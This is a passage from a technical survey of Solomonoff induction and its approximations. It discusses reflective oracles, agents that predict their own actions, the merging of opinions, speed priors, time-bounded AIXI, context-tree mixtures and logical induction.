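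With this prior, Bayesian players in a known repeated game eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round come close to tossing fair coins. If the players don't know the game, Bayesian planning may fail, because a player may wrongly believe that trying something new is too dangerous and never find out otherwise. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to her current credences, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. For any margin of error, the probability that each player is within that margin of a best response then converges to 1. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so all these strategies can be limit computable too.

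Earlier impossibility theorems had made such results look unlikely. John Nachbar's theorem assumes, roughly, that for every randomising strategy in the set there is a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomising strategy would make with more than some fixed probability. The reflective set does not satisfy this assumption. In round t, one of its members does the opposite of what the t-th program on the list would do, so every deterministic strategy eventually makes a move that this member would never make.

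Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different problem. If the payoffs in matching pennies vary by tiny random amounts, exact ties have probability zero, so rational players never randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of games doesn't allow arbitrary changes like these. The oracle also has some freedom in how it handles programs that get stuck, which can be used to adjust the players' beliefs until two actions are exactly equal in value. This answers the objection mathematically, but the result looks fragile because the players can learn to predict each other only if the oracle tunes their beliefs with infinite precision.

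### Agents that predict their own actions

In these solutions, each player is uncertain about the game and the other players but treats her own choices as coming from outside. Cole Wyeth and Hutter tried a more unified approach in other work from 2025. As Meulemans and colleagues describe it, their agent uses an ordinary Solomonoff prior to predict a single sequence of its own actions and observations, and plans with those predictions. The agent's behaviour isn't lower semicomputable, so its hypotheses still don't include that behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter call the consequences embeddedness failures, and show that the agent fails to learn from certain uncomputable sequences of actions and observations.

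Meulemans and colleagues keep the single sequence but make each hypothesis a "universe", which describes the agent and its surroundings together. The agent updates on its own actions as well as its observations, so an action can be evidence about the rest of the world.

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a similar program. The agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to universes where both cooperate, 0.4 to universes where both defect, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed outcomes. The players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Given that the agent cooperates, its opponent cooperates with probability 0.8, so cooperating has an expected value of 2.4. Given that the agent defects, its opponent cooperates with probability 0.2, so defecting has an expected value of 1.8. The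 agent therefore cooperates. An agent that ignored the evidence from its own action would assign a probability of 0.5 to its opponent cooperating. It would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, and would defect.

Decision theorists disagree about this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause its opponent's. For prediction, however, Solomonoff priors link an agent to others like it. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long and its world contains a copy, a description of both can include the code once, with a short instruction to use it twice. The prior probability of the pair is then closer to 2^(−1000) than to 2^(−2000). Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for every choice of universal machine, the Solomonoff prior over universes contains such links of any strength.

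Meulemans and colleagues construct two sets of universes that can contain such agents. One uses reflective oracles, and the other uses what they call a reflective universal inductor, a weighted average of the predictions of all programs that can query that same average. For example, a program can query whether the inductor gives a probability above 0.7 that the next bit is 1, given certain data. The answer depends on the behaviour of programs that make such queries themselves, so Meulemans and colleagues have to prove that a consistent inductor exists. They don't know whether each choice of weights allows only one such inductor.

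| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a program can ask about | Any program that uses the oracle | The inductor's own predictions |
| Probability from programs that get stuck | The oracle assigns it to 0 or 1 | It is left out of the average |
| Agents' priors | Can differ | All the same |
| Questions for each bit of output | No limit | The program fixes a limit before it starts asking |
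| Planning | Over the whole future | A limited number of steps, with some error |

The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original idea, because programs that get stuck don't influence its predictions. However, its programs can ask the oracle only a fixed number of questions, and an agent may need infinitely many to calculate exact expected rewards. The limit does prevent small changes in the oracle's answers from causing sudden jumps in a program's behaviour, and this continuity is useful in a fixed-point argument.

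Meulemans and colleagues prove grain-of-truth theorems for both sets. If one or more of their agents use a reflective oracle and interact in an environment that a program with the same oracle can run, the resulting universe is in the set. The prior gives that universe positive probability, so with probability 1 the agents' predictions converge to the true probabilities, including those of their own actions. The theorem for inductors covers agents that look a limited number of steps ahead and may be slightly wrong about which action is best. If they gradually look further ahead and reduce their errors towards zero, they eventually act almost as well as possible according to their own beliefs.

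Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agents never take. If an agent is convinced that doing anything unusual would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, it never does anything unusual and so never discovers its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any deterministic behaviour in any deterministic environment, some beliefs of this kind make that behaviour look best. They also prove that agents that always look a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to find the best response to their own beliefs, even when their prior has a grain of truth.

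### Could a physical agent adopt a reflective prior?

Reflective oracles allow a universal prior to include its own users without contradiction, but the prior is still uncomputable. If a program could produce a reflective oracle's answers, the weighted average of all the strategies on the list would be a computable prior that dominated every computable prior, which Putnam's diagonal argument rules out. The argument about bets on coins therefore applies to a reflective prior as well as to M.

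A limit-computable oracle is some improvement on AIXI, whose exact choices are not even limit computable. But if an agent estimates the oracle's answers for an hour and then uses the estimates it has, another program can run the same procedure for the same hour, compute what the agent will predict about it, and do the opposite. The oracle's randomness prevents this only if the other program can't calculate the probability of each answer.

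All these results also assume that every agent consults the same oracle. Suppose Anna and Ben want to show the same side of their coins, and each asks whether the other will probably show heads. With one consistent oracle, both always show heads, and with another, both always show tails. If Anna uses the heads oracle and Ben uses the tails oracle, each is certain what the other will show and is always wrong. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify for people in general, but tentatively suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Meulemans and colleagues also count the assumption among the main limitations of their work, along with their agents being uncomputable.

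The problem of size also remains. Demski and Garrabrant observe that agents with reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs. Emmy has neither that power nor that knowledge, and a consistent way to think about herself doesn't give her either.

Whether these limits matter for M depends on what the world contains. If physical agents and everything else are computable, apart from chance events with computable probabilities, then M already has a grain of truth about our world. It leaves out only agents that use M exactly, and on this assumption none exist. Reflective priors are needed for a world of ideal reasoners. The problem for physical agents is that the prior each one actually uses may leave out the others. If two deterministic programs play matching pennies based on their predictions, at least one of them has a prior that assigns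 their game probability zero.

Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a neural network trained on interactions between agents may be a practical counterpart of their inductor, because it makes predictions without simulating any agent. But they expect any practical version to lack a grain of truth, and they leave open how much of the benefit would remain.

A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, a 2018 online post that covers part of Demski and Garrabrant's argument, doubts that such ideals can guide embedded agents at all. Any agent we can build is a single program, and any averaging it does over hypotheses happens inside that program. Solomonoff's theory then describes only the extra advantage of doing the averaging uncomputably. A strong chess player may choose the same moves that would result from polling every possible player and giving more weight to the successful ones, but she isn't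 following that procedure even approximately.

Another commenter replied that searching every possible continuation of a chess game is also infeasible, yet programs play well by searching a few moves ahead and estimating the rest. The first commenter answered that many infinite series add up to π, but some are much more accurate than others after ten terms, so adding up to π doesn't explain why a series is accurate after ten terms.

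## Computable approximations and what they lose

Most defenders of M accept that no agent will ever calculate it exactly. They argue that this does little harm, because programs can approximate M and faster computers will approximate it better. Neth grants that an ideal nobody can reach may still be valuable, but he objects that approximations lose a property defenders need to answer critics who call M arbitrary.

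### Approximating M under a time limit

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a convenient way to organise the search. A computer works in phases, and in phase i it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. In phase 30, a 10-bit program gets about a million steps, a 20-bit program gets 1,024 and a 30-bit program gets one. The next phase doubles the time for each of these programs and includes programs one bit longer. To estimate M(x), the computer adds 2^(−|p|) for each minimal program that has printed something beginning with x.

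The estimate can only rise towards M(x), but it may still jump in a late phase. No program can calculate, for every string, how many phases are enough.

To make a forecast, an agent has to stop the approximation at some point. She might run phase n after seeing n bits, rescale her estimates for the two possible next bits to add up to 1, and answer 1/2 if no program has printed either continuation. Multiplying her successive forecasts gives a probability for any string, so her method defines a computable prior, and other schedules define other computable priors.

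Neth's argument doesn't depend on the schedule. He assumes only that a usable approximation is a computable probability distribution, so that the agent always gets an answer and her credences are coherent.

### Neth's dilemma

M depends on the choice of universal machine. In an ordinary programming language, the shortest program for endless 0s is probably shorter than the shortest for ten 0s followed by endless 1s. Someone could design a language in which the reverse is true, and the Solomonoff prior for that language might favour a 1 after ten 0s. Defenders answer that the predictions of all Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate, so the choice of language stops mattering.

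This answer relies on dominance. If machine U can simulate machine V, U's prior dominates V's. V's prior is then absolutely continuous with respect to U's, meaning that any event with positive probability under V's prior also has positive probability under U's.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two priors P and Q update on the same data, and P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then P gives probability 1 to their converging. This means that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. Since U and V can simulate each other, the theorem applies in both directions to their Solomonoff priors, once these have been normalised. Roughly, this is because U's prior can never fall more than a fixed number of points behind V's in total score. If their forecasts kept differing noticeably, U's prior would fall behind without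 limit on data that followed V's forecasts.

Convergence can be slow. In an example from QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a sceptic and an optimist watch the same coin. The sceptic first gives heads a probability of 1/9 and the optimist 8/9, but neither rules out any bias between 0 and 1. In 80 simulated series, with each coin's bias drawn from the sceptic's prior, the largest difference between their probabilities still averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Neth accepts long-run agreement for the sake of argument, but points out that it gives nobody a reason to prefer one machine's forecasts today. Two Solomonoff priors also never agree on certain exceptional sequences.

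Approximations lack even the long-run guarantee. By Putnam's argument, each of them gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences. When they do, absolute continuity fails and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer applies. Any computable prior can be mixed with a small credence in its own diagonal sequence to produce another computable prior, which gives positive probability to that sequence even though the original rules it out.

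Defenders of M can therefore guarantee agreement only among priors that nobody can calculate. If they instead recommend priors that people can use, they can't promise that the arbitrary choices will stop mattering. Choosing one "natural" universal machine wouldn't avoid the problem, because two people could still approximate the same Solomonoff prior in different ways.

### How shared evidence can drive two priors apart

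Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* covers the case without absolute continuity. It assumes that the data will eventually settle every question, and that Q gives positive probability to any finite stretch of data that P does. Let r be the highest probability P gives to any event that has probability zero under Q. Then P gives probability 1−r to the two priors converging, and probability r to their moving towards maximal disagreement, where some event has probability near 1 under P and near 0 under Q. P therefore gives probability zero to any other outcome, such as a moderate disagreement that lasts forever.

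Suppose Clara and David are both 99% confident that their data come from a fair coin. Clara gives the other 1% to the data being 01 repeated forever, and David gives his to 0011 repeated forever. Both priors are computable, and the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most 0.01.

Suppose the data alternate. The second bit rules out David's pattern, so he treats every bit afterwards as a fair toss. Clara's credence in her pattern is about 24% after five bits, 91% after ten and 99.99% after twenty. She becomes almost certain that the data will alternate forever, while David gives this probability zero. The largest difference between the probabilities they give the same event has risen from 0.01 to nearly 1, although they saw the same data and both updated correctly.

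If the data had come from a fair coin, a few tosses would almost certainly have ruled out both patterns, and Clara and David would have agreed exactly from then on. Before seeing any data, each therefore assigns a probability of 99% to eventual agreement and 1% to maximal disagreement, as the theorem requires. With real approximations of M, they might disagree about patterns that one search finds in time and the other doesn't.

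"Maximal disagreement" concerns the whole infinite future, so two agents can come close to it and still make nearly the same bets on the next bit. Suppose Clara uses Laplace's rule, and David gives 1% of his credence to endless 0s and the rest to Laplace's rule. After a million 0s, David is almost certain that the 0s will never end. Clara gives this probability zero, because her probability that the next n bits are all 0 shrinks toward zero as n grows. They disagree almost completely by the theorem's measure, but Clara's probability that the next bit is 0 is 1,000,001/1,000,002, and David's is only slightly higher.

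A prior can give a sequence probability zero and still learn to predict it. But it can't learn to predict its own diagonal sequence, because it never gives the correct next bit a probability much above 1/2. An approximation that includes another's diagonal sequence will forever make visibly better forecasts on that sequence than the other will. Neth's conclusion still holds for these sequences, but a failure of absolute continuity doesn't by itself show that two forecasters will differ in practice.

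### Improving the approximation as data arrive

A defender could object that the agent doesn't have to keep the same approximation forever. She can search for longer as her data grow, so that any particular program eventually gets as much time as she likes.

But she was already doing this when she ran phase n after n bits. If a program decides how long to search at each stage, the whole series of improvements is a single computable predictor, with a diagonal sequence of its own. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints that sequence by running her method and printing the opposite of each prediction. To print n bits, it must repeat her searches, which take more than 2^n steps. But in phase n, her schedule gives a 1,000-bit program only 2^(n−1000) steps. She starts running the right program once n reaches 1,000, but she always stops it before it has printed as many bits as she has seen. Allowing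 more steps in each phase wouldn't help, because the program would then have longer searches to repeat.

The agent could choose her search times by tossing coins. If she always reaches an answer eventually, a program can compute the average of her forecasts over all possible tosses, and this average has a diagonal sequence too. She could also search longer whenever engineers give her a faster computer. Her program then no longer fixes the schedule, but if another program could simulate her, the engineers and everything that influences them, the diagonal construction still works in principle.

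A growing time limit still helps, because it lets the agent discover any pattern that some program prints quickly enough, including patterns that a fixed limit might miss. But no computable schedule raises the limit fast enough for every computable pattern.

### Agreeing on which patterns to ignore

Another response is to restrict the approximations people may use. Suppose everyone agrees to consider only patterns whose first n bits a program can print in at most n² steps, with extra time for short strings where necessary. A computer can list these patterns by cutting off programs that exceed the limit and filling in the remaining bits with 0s. People may weight the patterns differently, as long as every weight is positive. Each prior is then absolutely continuous with respect to the others, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies again.

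Neth replies that this gives up the reason for wanting M. M is supposed to detect any computable pattern, but everyone in this group has ruled out some computable patterns before seeing any data. They are guaranteed to agree, but they could agree on bad forecasts. The philosopher John Earman suggests that shared judgments about which hypotheses have probability zero may help to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart make a related point in response, finding no principle of rationality that would require people to start with the same judgments.

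Still, the restriction may matter little if the ignored patterns take a lot of computation to produce. For the agent who runs phase n after n bits, printing the first 400 bits of her diagonal sequence by repeating her searches would take more than 2^400 steps. That is about 10^120, roughly as many operations as the universe has performed so far. Unless there is a shortcut, she will never see much more of that sequence. But she would never get that far either, because her own searches would take nearly as many steps.

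This trade-off makes the blind spots of practical predictors hard to dismiss. If a laptop can make a forecast in one second, another laptop with a copy of the program can produce its diagonal sequence at about one bit per second. This matters little in weather forecasting, because the weather isn't chosen to make the forecasts wrong, but it matters to someone betting against a rival who has a copy of her program. Some computable priors also miss patterns that take almost no computation to produce, as Laplace's rule misses alternating bits. A good substitute for M should therefore at least be guaranteed to learn every pattern that takes little computation to produce.

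The computer scientist Vladimir Vovk proved in 1989 that such guarantees are possible with a moderate amount of computation. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes his method. The user sets limits on how much of a program a hypothesis may read and how long it may take to calculate a probability. For suitable limits, a single predictor learns every source within them and runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length n, such as n² or n³. Because the user must choose the limits in advance, she may allow n² steps and miss a source that needs n³.

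### Speed priors

Schmidhuber's speed prior gives slower programs less weight instead of setting a fixed time limit. Doubling a program's running time halves its contribution.

He describes the prior with a procedure for generating data at random. A computer tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, the computer runs a program with a limit of 2^i steps. Whenever the program needs another bit, the computer tosses a coin to supply it and halves the limit. The probability that the output begins with x is, roughly, the speed prior of x. Filan and colleagues show that an L-bit program that prints x in t steps contributes about 2^(−2L)/t to this probability, and they introduce a variant in which it contributes 2^(−L)/t.

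For example, suppose a 20-bit program prints a million 0s in a million steps. It contributes 2^(−20) to M, and about 2^(−40) to the variant, since a million is about 2^20. The penalty for slowness grows with the data. Suppose one program takes n steps to print n bits, and another takes n² steps but is 20 bits shorter. The slow program contributes more at first, but the fast one overtakes it after about a million bits.

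Neither speed prior dominates every computable prior, but both learn patterns that can be computed quickly enough. If a 300-bit program prints the first n bits of the data in n² steps, the variant gives those bits a probability of at least 2^(−300)/n². By the same reasoning as for M, its best guesses include at most 300 + 2 log₂ n mistakes. This limit is about 340 for the first million bits and 360 for the first billion, while M's limit is 300 however long the data continue.

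| | Original speed prior | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on a pattern that a program can print in polynomial time | Grow at most like log n | Grow at most like log n |
| Extra mistakes on random data whose probabilities a program can calculate in polynomial time | No known guarantee | Grow at most like √(n log n) |
| Time to calculate a probability, in the worst case | At most exponential | At most doubly exponential |
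| Time to calculate a probability, on a pattern that a program can print in polynomial time | Polynomial | At most exponential |

The extra mistakes in the table are those beyond what someone who knew the source would be expected to make. They become an ever smaller share of all the forecasts. The proof doesn't work for the original speed prior because that prior counts program length twice. A program that prints n random bits must usually be about n bits long, so the original prior gives those bits a probability of roughly 2^(−2n) instead of 2^(−n). Filan and colleagues suspect that the guarantee fails for the original prior but leave the question open.

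Both speed priors are computable because a user can calculate how much she might be missing, which she can't do for M. After k phases of Schmidhuber's search, the uncounted programs can add at most 2^(−k) to the original speed prior. Filan and colleagues prove a weaker limit of about 2/k for the variant, because there may be many long programs that run quickly. Their method needs 24 phases and about 770 million steps to get within 10% of a probability of about one in a million under the original prior. Under the variant, it needs about 21 million phases, each taking roughly twice as long as the one before, which no computer could ever complete. A faster method may exist, since they prove only that calculating the variant takes more than polynomial time.

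That lower bound comes from another diagonal argument, which applies to both priors. If a program could calculate either prior in polynomial time, even to within a small percentage, the diagonal sequence built to defeat its predictions would be one of the polynomial-time patterns that the prior is guaranteed to learn. So a predictor that learns every polynomial-time pattern can't always run in polynomial time. The original speed prior can still be fast on the patterns it is guaranteed to learn, because the calculation only has to take longer on other data.

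Speed priors also answer part of Neth's objection. Suppose two people use the variant with different universal machines, and on each machine some 300-bit program prints the first n bits of the data in n² steps. Each person makes at most about 340 mistakes in the first million bits, so their best guesses differ at most about 680 times. They can therefore expect to agree almost always about patterns that are quick to compute, without fixing a time limit in advance. Neth could fairly reply that this assumes the world's patterns are quick to compute. That assumption is weaker than those of most statistical models, but stronger than computability alone.

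### Time-bounded AIXI

A prior is of little use to an agent that can't do the computation needed to plan with it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that AIXI, the ideal agent that plans with a version of M, maximises expected reward without accounting for the computation this takes. Hutter proposed a computable version that limits program length to l and computation time to t per round of interaction.

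In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter writes that the ideal result would be an agent that takes time t per round and does at least as well as every other agent that takes time t. He warns that such an agent may not exist, just as no computable prior dominates all other computable priors. The agent he proposes instead takes longer than the agents it competes with.

The agent considers every program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per round. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will achieve. The agent discards any program that lacks a formal proof, no longer than a chosen limit, that its estimates never exceed its true expected reward under AIXI's uncomputable prior. It then follows the remaining program with the highest estimate.

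This shows how a computable agent can use an uncomputable prior as a standard without calculating it. Dai had no theory of what such an agent should do when it couldn't prove which option was better. Hutter's agent considers only programs with proofs, and follows the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It can use any pattern that one of these programs can learn to use. A program that would do very well has no influence if its proof is too long or its reward estimate is too low.

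According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, the agent's computation time per round is proportional to 2^l · t. If l is only 100 bits and t is a millisecond, trying every program in turn would take about 4 × 10^19 years per round. Before the first round, the agent also has to search through all possible proofs up to a permitted length, which takes time that grows exponentially with that length.

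In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter also considers restricting the agent's prior to environments whose programs are short and fast enough. Planning with this prior takes about 2^l times as long as planning for a single known environment. In both designs the limits are fixed, so the agent can't count on learning a pattern that needs a longer or slower program, however much data it sees.

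### Context-tree mixtures

Practical approximations usually don't search through all programs. Neth's example is *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Joel Veness and colleagues, 2011), which describes an agent that predicts with a context-tree mixture. This mixture includes only hypotheses in which the probability of the next bit depends on a limited number of recent bits.

Each hypothesis is a tree that specifies which recent bits matter for predicting the next one. One tree uses no past bits, another uses the last bit, and a third uses the last bit and, only if that was a 1, the bit before it. For each setting of the bits it uses, called a context, the tree counts the 0s and 1s that have followed. If a 1 has followed k of the m previous occurrences of a context, the tree assigns probability (k + 1/2)/(m + 1) to the next bit being 1, which is close to Laplace's rule.

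The mixture averages the forecasts of all the trees up to a chosen depth, starting with more weight on smaller trees and updating by conditionalization. There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits, and more than 10^180 that look back at most ten. The computer can calculate the exact average without going through the trees one by one. At each point in the largest tree, it gives half the weight to stopping there and half to looking one bit further back. Each new bit changes these averages along only one path through the tree, so with a depth of ten, the computer updates 11 points per bit.

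On alternating data, a tree that predicts from the last bit soon gives high probability to 1 after 0 and to 0 after 1. The mixture gives the first 1,000 bits a probability of at least 1 in 13,000, so it falls at most about 14 points behind someone who knew the pattern from the start. Laplace's rule falls more than 1,000 points behind. More generally, if the next bit's probabilities depend only on recent bits within the mixture's depth, the mixture's total score falls behind the true source's by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of bits.

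The mixture can fail on patterns that need a longer memory than it has. Suppose the data repeat a block of 100 zeros followed by a single 1, and the mixture looks back 20 bits. After 20 zeros, the next bit is 0 in 80 cases out of 81. The mixture therefore gives a 1 a probability of about 1/81 each time, and its best guess is wrong at every 1. A short program can count to 100, so M and both speed priors would learn the pattern.

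A depth of 100 would solve this problem, but greater depth doesn't turn a context-tree mixture into M. If the data have a 1 at each prime-numbered position and a 0 everywhere else, no fixed number of recent bits is always enough to determine whether the next position is prime. A mixture of any fixed depth will keep making mistakes, though a short program can test each position. Someone who agrees with Carnap that such laws aren't worth learning may need only a deep enough context-tree mixture. Such a mixture approximates M only in the looser sense that it averages over many hypotheses and favours simple ones.

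## Beliefs that are uncomputable only in the limit: logical induction

All the substitutes for M described so far are fixed computable priors, so each has a diagonal sequence that it never learns. Instead of a fixed prior, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer process, called a logical inductor, that issues new probabilities every day. These change as the process computes for longer, as well as when new observations arrive. A program can compute each day's probabilities, but their limit is uncomputable and, as a prior over data, dominates M.

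### Changing one's mind by thinking

Someone who wants to know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 can find out by calculating, without any experiments. Until she has done the calculation, a probability of about 1/10 seems reasonable.

The laws of probability don't allow this. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because the digit follows from arithmetic alone. She would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Conditionalization doesn't help, because it changes credences only when evidence arrives, and a coherent agent learns nothing from a calculation.

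Agents that approximate M are also uncertain in this way about whether a program that is still running will ever print x. Their lower bounds on M(x) leave out the program until it prints x, whereas a logical inductor assigns a probability to the statement that it eventually will.

An agent with coherent beliefs about all of arithmetic would need an uncomputable prior even if it never observed anything. Suppose a program could compute coherent probabilities that give 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A second program could then build a list by going through all arithmetical sentences and adding either the sentence or its negation. At each step, it would calculate the probability of the whole list under each choice, more and more precisely, until it found one that was above zero. The resulting list would be consistent, contain every theorem and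 settle every arithmetical sentence. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that no formula of arithmetic can define a prior that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, not just every theorem. When they require only what follows from provability, they find priors that arithmetic can define but no program can compute.

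### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the probability of a sentence on some day is 0.3, anyone can buy or sell tickets for it at 30 cents that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly publishes a list of proved sentences.

A trader is a program that decides each day how many tickets to buy or sell at any given prices. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, though *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this particular limit isn't crucial. To value a trader's tickets, one considers every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far. The trader exploits the prices if there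 is a limit to how much it could lose, over all days and all such labellings, but no limit to how much it could gain. A series of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

Ordinary coherence protects an agent against every set of bets that is certain to lose money, including those that only someone with unlimited computing power could find. The logical induction criterion protects it only against strategies that an efficient program could carry out.

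Suppose the theorem prover has proved that 1 + 1 = 2, but the price stays at 50 cents. A trader that buys one ticket a day then gains 50 cents a day without risk, and its total gain grows without limit. The price therefore has to rise. If it were 1 − 1/k dollars on the kth day after the proof, the trader would gain only about $14 in the first million days, but its total gain would still grow without limit. If the price were 1 − 1/2^k dollars, the total gain would never exceed $1, and this strategy would no longer exploit the prices.

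Traders can also correct prices long before a proof appears. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this for a given input is to run the program on it. Suppose also that on each day n, the price of "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" is 60 cents. A trader can buy one ticket, wait until the theorem prover has checked that output, and then buy a ticket for a later output. The trader gains 40 cents each time and never has more than 60 cents at risk. The price of the nth sentence on day n must therefore approach $1, even if its proof is still far off. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this holds for any series of theorems that an efficient program can write down. If no efficient method predicts certain remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents before the theorem prover reaches them.

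A trader doesn't need to know what a sentence means. Suppose the theorem prover has shown that A or B is true, but the axioms can't settle which. If a ticket for A costs 20 cents and a ticket for B costs 30 cents, ten of each cost $5 and are together worth at least $10.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm sets each day's prices in three steps:

1. It lists the traders by pairing every program with every suitable time limit. A program that exceeds its limit makes no trade that day. On day n, the algorithm considers the first n traders on the list.
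2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down each copy's trades so that it can't lose more than its budget. It then adds up all the trades, giving the copy of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars the weight 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can lose at most $2 in total, and if any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too.
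3. It looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars that day, whichever sentences are true. The combined trader's gains then add up to less than $1 over all time, so neither it nor any efficient trader exploits the prices.

The last step looks circular because the trades depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring every trader's orders to be continuous, so that a small change in price causes only a small change in the number of tickets. Suppose the first trader buys 0.9 − p tickets for a sentence when the price is p dollars, and sells if this number is negative. The second buys 0.3 − p and has half as much weight. At 70 cents, the first buys 0.2 tickets and the second sells 0.4. These orders cancel after weighting, so the combined trader does nothing.

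Suppose a rule adjusts the prices of many sentences' tickets at once, raising the price of every ticket the combined trader would buy and lowering the price of every ticket it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices, the combined trader buys only tickets that already cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't gain. The algorithm tries lists of fractions one at a time until it finds prices close enough to these.

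### The limit and the Solomonoff prior

The price of each sentence converges, because if it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are coherent and give probability 1 to every theorem, so by the argument about arithmetic, no program can compute them. They are limit computable, because the daily prices approach them.

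If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If its price instead sank towards zero, a trader could buy one ticket for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on. The trader could collect any number of tickets for at most $1 in total, and no proof would rule out that they all pay.

A logical inductor can learn from observations. Let b₁ be the sentence that the first bit of data is a 1, b₂ the sentence that the second bit is a 1, and so on, and suppose the axioms place no constraints on these bits. The limiting price of "b₁ is false and b₂ is true" is then the prior probability of the string 01. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this prior dominates M. It therefore learns every computable sequence, as M does, but unlike M it is a probability distribution.

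M doesn't dominate this prior in return. The limiting prices give a positive probability to receiving data in which the nth bit answers the nth question in arithmetic and the answers are consistent with one another and with the axioms. M gives such data probability zero, because otherwise a machine fed with coin tosses could print a complete and consistent set of answers with positive probability, and no machine can.

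This partly answers Dai's complaint that M excludes uncomputable worlds. In the earlier example of a beacon that flashes the digits of h, the astronomer's hypothesis is that, for every n, the nth flash is a 1 exactly when the nth program halts. A program can write out this endless list of sentences, and the limiting prices give positive probability to any consistent list that a program can write out. They therefore give positive probability to her hypothesis, which M could only imitate. Some digits remain uncertain, because if a program never halts but the axioms can't prove it, the limiting probability that it halts stays above zero. But for any number of steps that a program can calculate from the date, the daily price of the claim that it halts within that many steps approaches zero.

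### Sentences that defy their own prices

Putnam's diagonal argument still applies to the daily prices. For each day n, consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If the price that day is 40 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy its tickets. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false and they should sell.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. The exact price still determines whether each sentence is true, but it is so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader with continuous orders can profit from the difference. If the sentences refer to 80 cents instead, their prices approach 80 cents, and if the proportion of true sentences converges, it converges to 80%. Reflective oracles avoid a similar contradiction by answering at random, and Wyeth and colleagues show how to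 approach these oracles in the limit too.

A computer could generate the logical inductor's own diagonal sequence in the same way, by making each bit a 1 exactly when that day's price for a 1 is below 50 cents. The inductor's same-day prices for a 1 would approach 50 cents, whereas M would eventually predict every bit correctly. Anyone can compute the nth bit later by looking up the price on day n, and the price of a statement about that bit then converges to the correct value, 0 or 1, but this happens too late to help the inductor predict the bit on day n.

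A logical inductor does better on sequences that are easier to compute. If an efficient program can print the data, the price of the correct next bit approaches $1 over time. Speed priors have a similar guarantee.

### Whether the agent has a prior

An agent that runs this algorithm bets each day at that day's prices, which a program calculates. So if an agent's beliefs are whatever it is prepared to act on, this agent doesn't have an uncomputable prior.

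A day's prices may not form a prior, because the algorithm gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero each day, and the prices may be incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which "A and B" costs 12 cents on day 17 while B alone costs 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second would give A a probability of 1,200% given B, so they cap such ratios at 100%.

Conditionalization also accounts for only some of the changes in the agent's probabilities. The agent can condition each day's prices on its observations so far, and the conditioned prices still satisfy the criterion if an efficient program could list those observations. But prices also change from one day to the next because the agent has done more calculation. When it works out the digit of π, its probability that the digit is 7 moves from 0.1 to 0 or 1 without any observation.

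One could try to save conditionalization by counting proofs as evidence. The agent would begin with a prior over all ways of labelling sentences true or false, including labellings with contradictions it hasn't noticed yet, and condition on the axioms one at a time. M could supply such a prior if each bit gave the truth value of a sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that this doesn't work because M gives the axioms learned so far a combined probability that shrinks to zero as the list grows, so its predictions given those axioms may go wrong. The limiting prices of a logical inductor that starts without any axioms of arithmetic avoid this problem, but the agent can't compute them.

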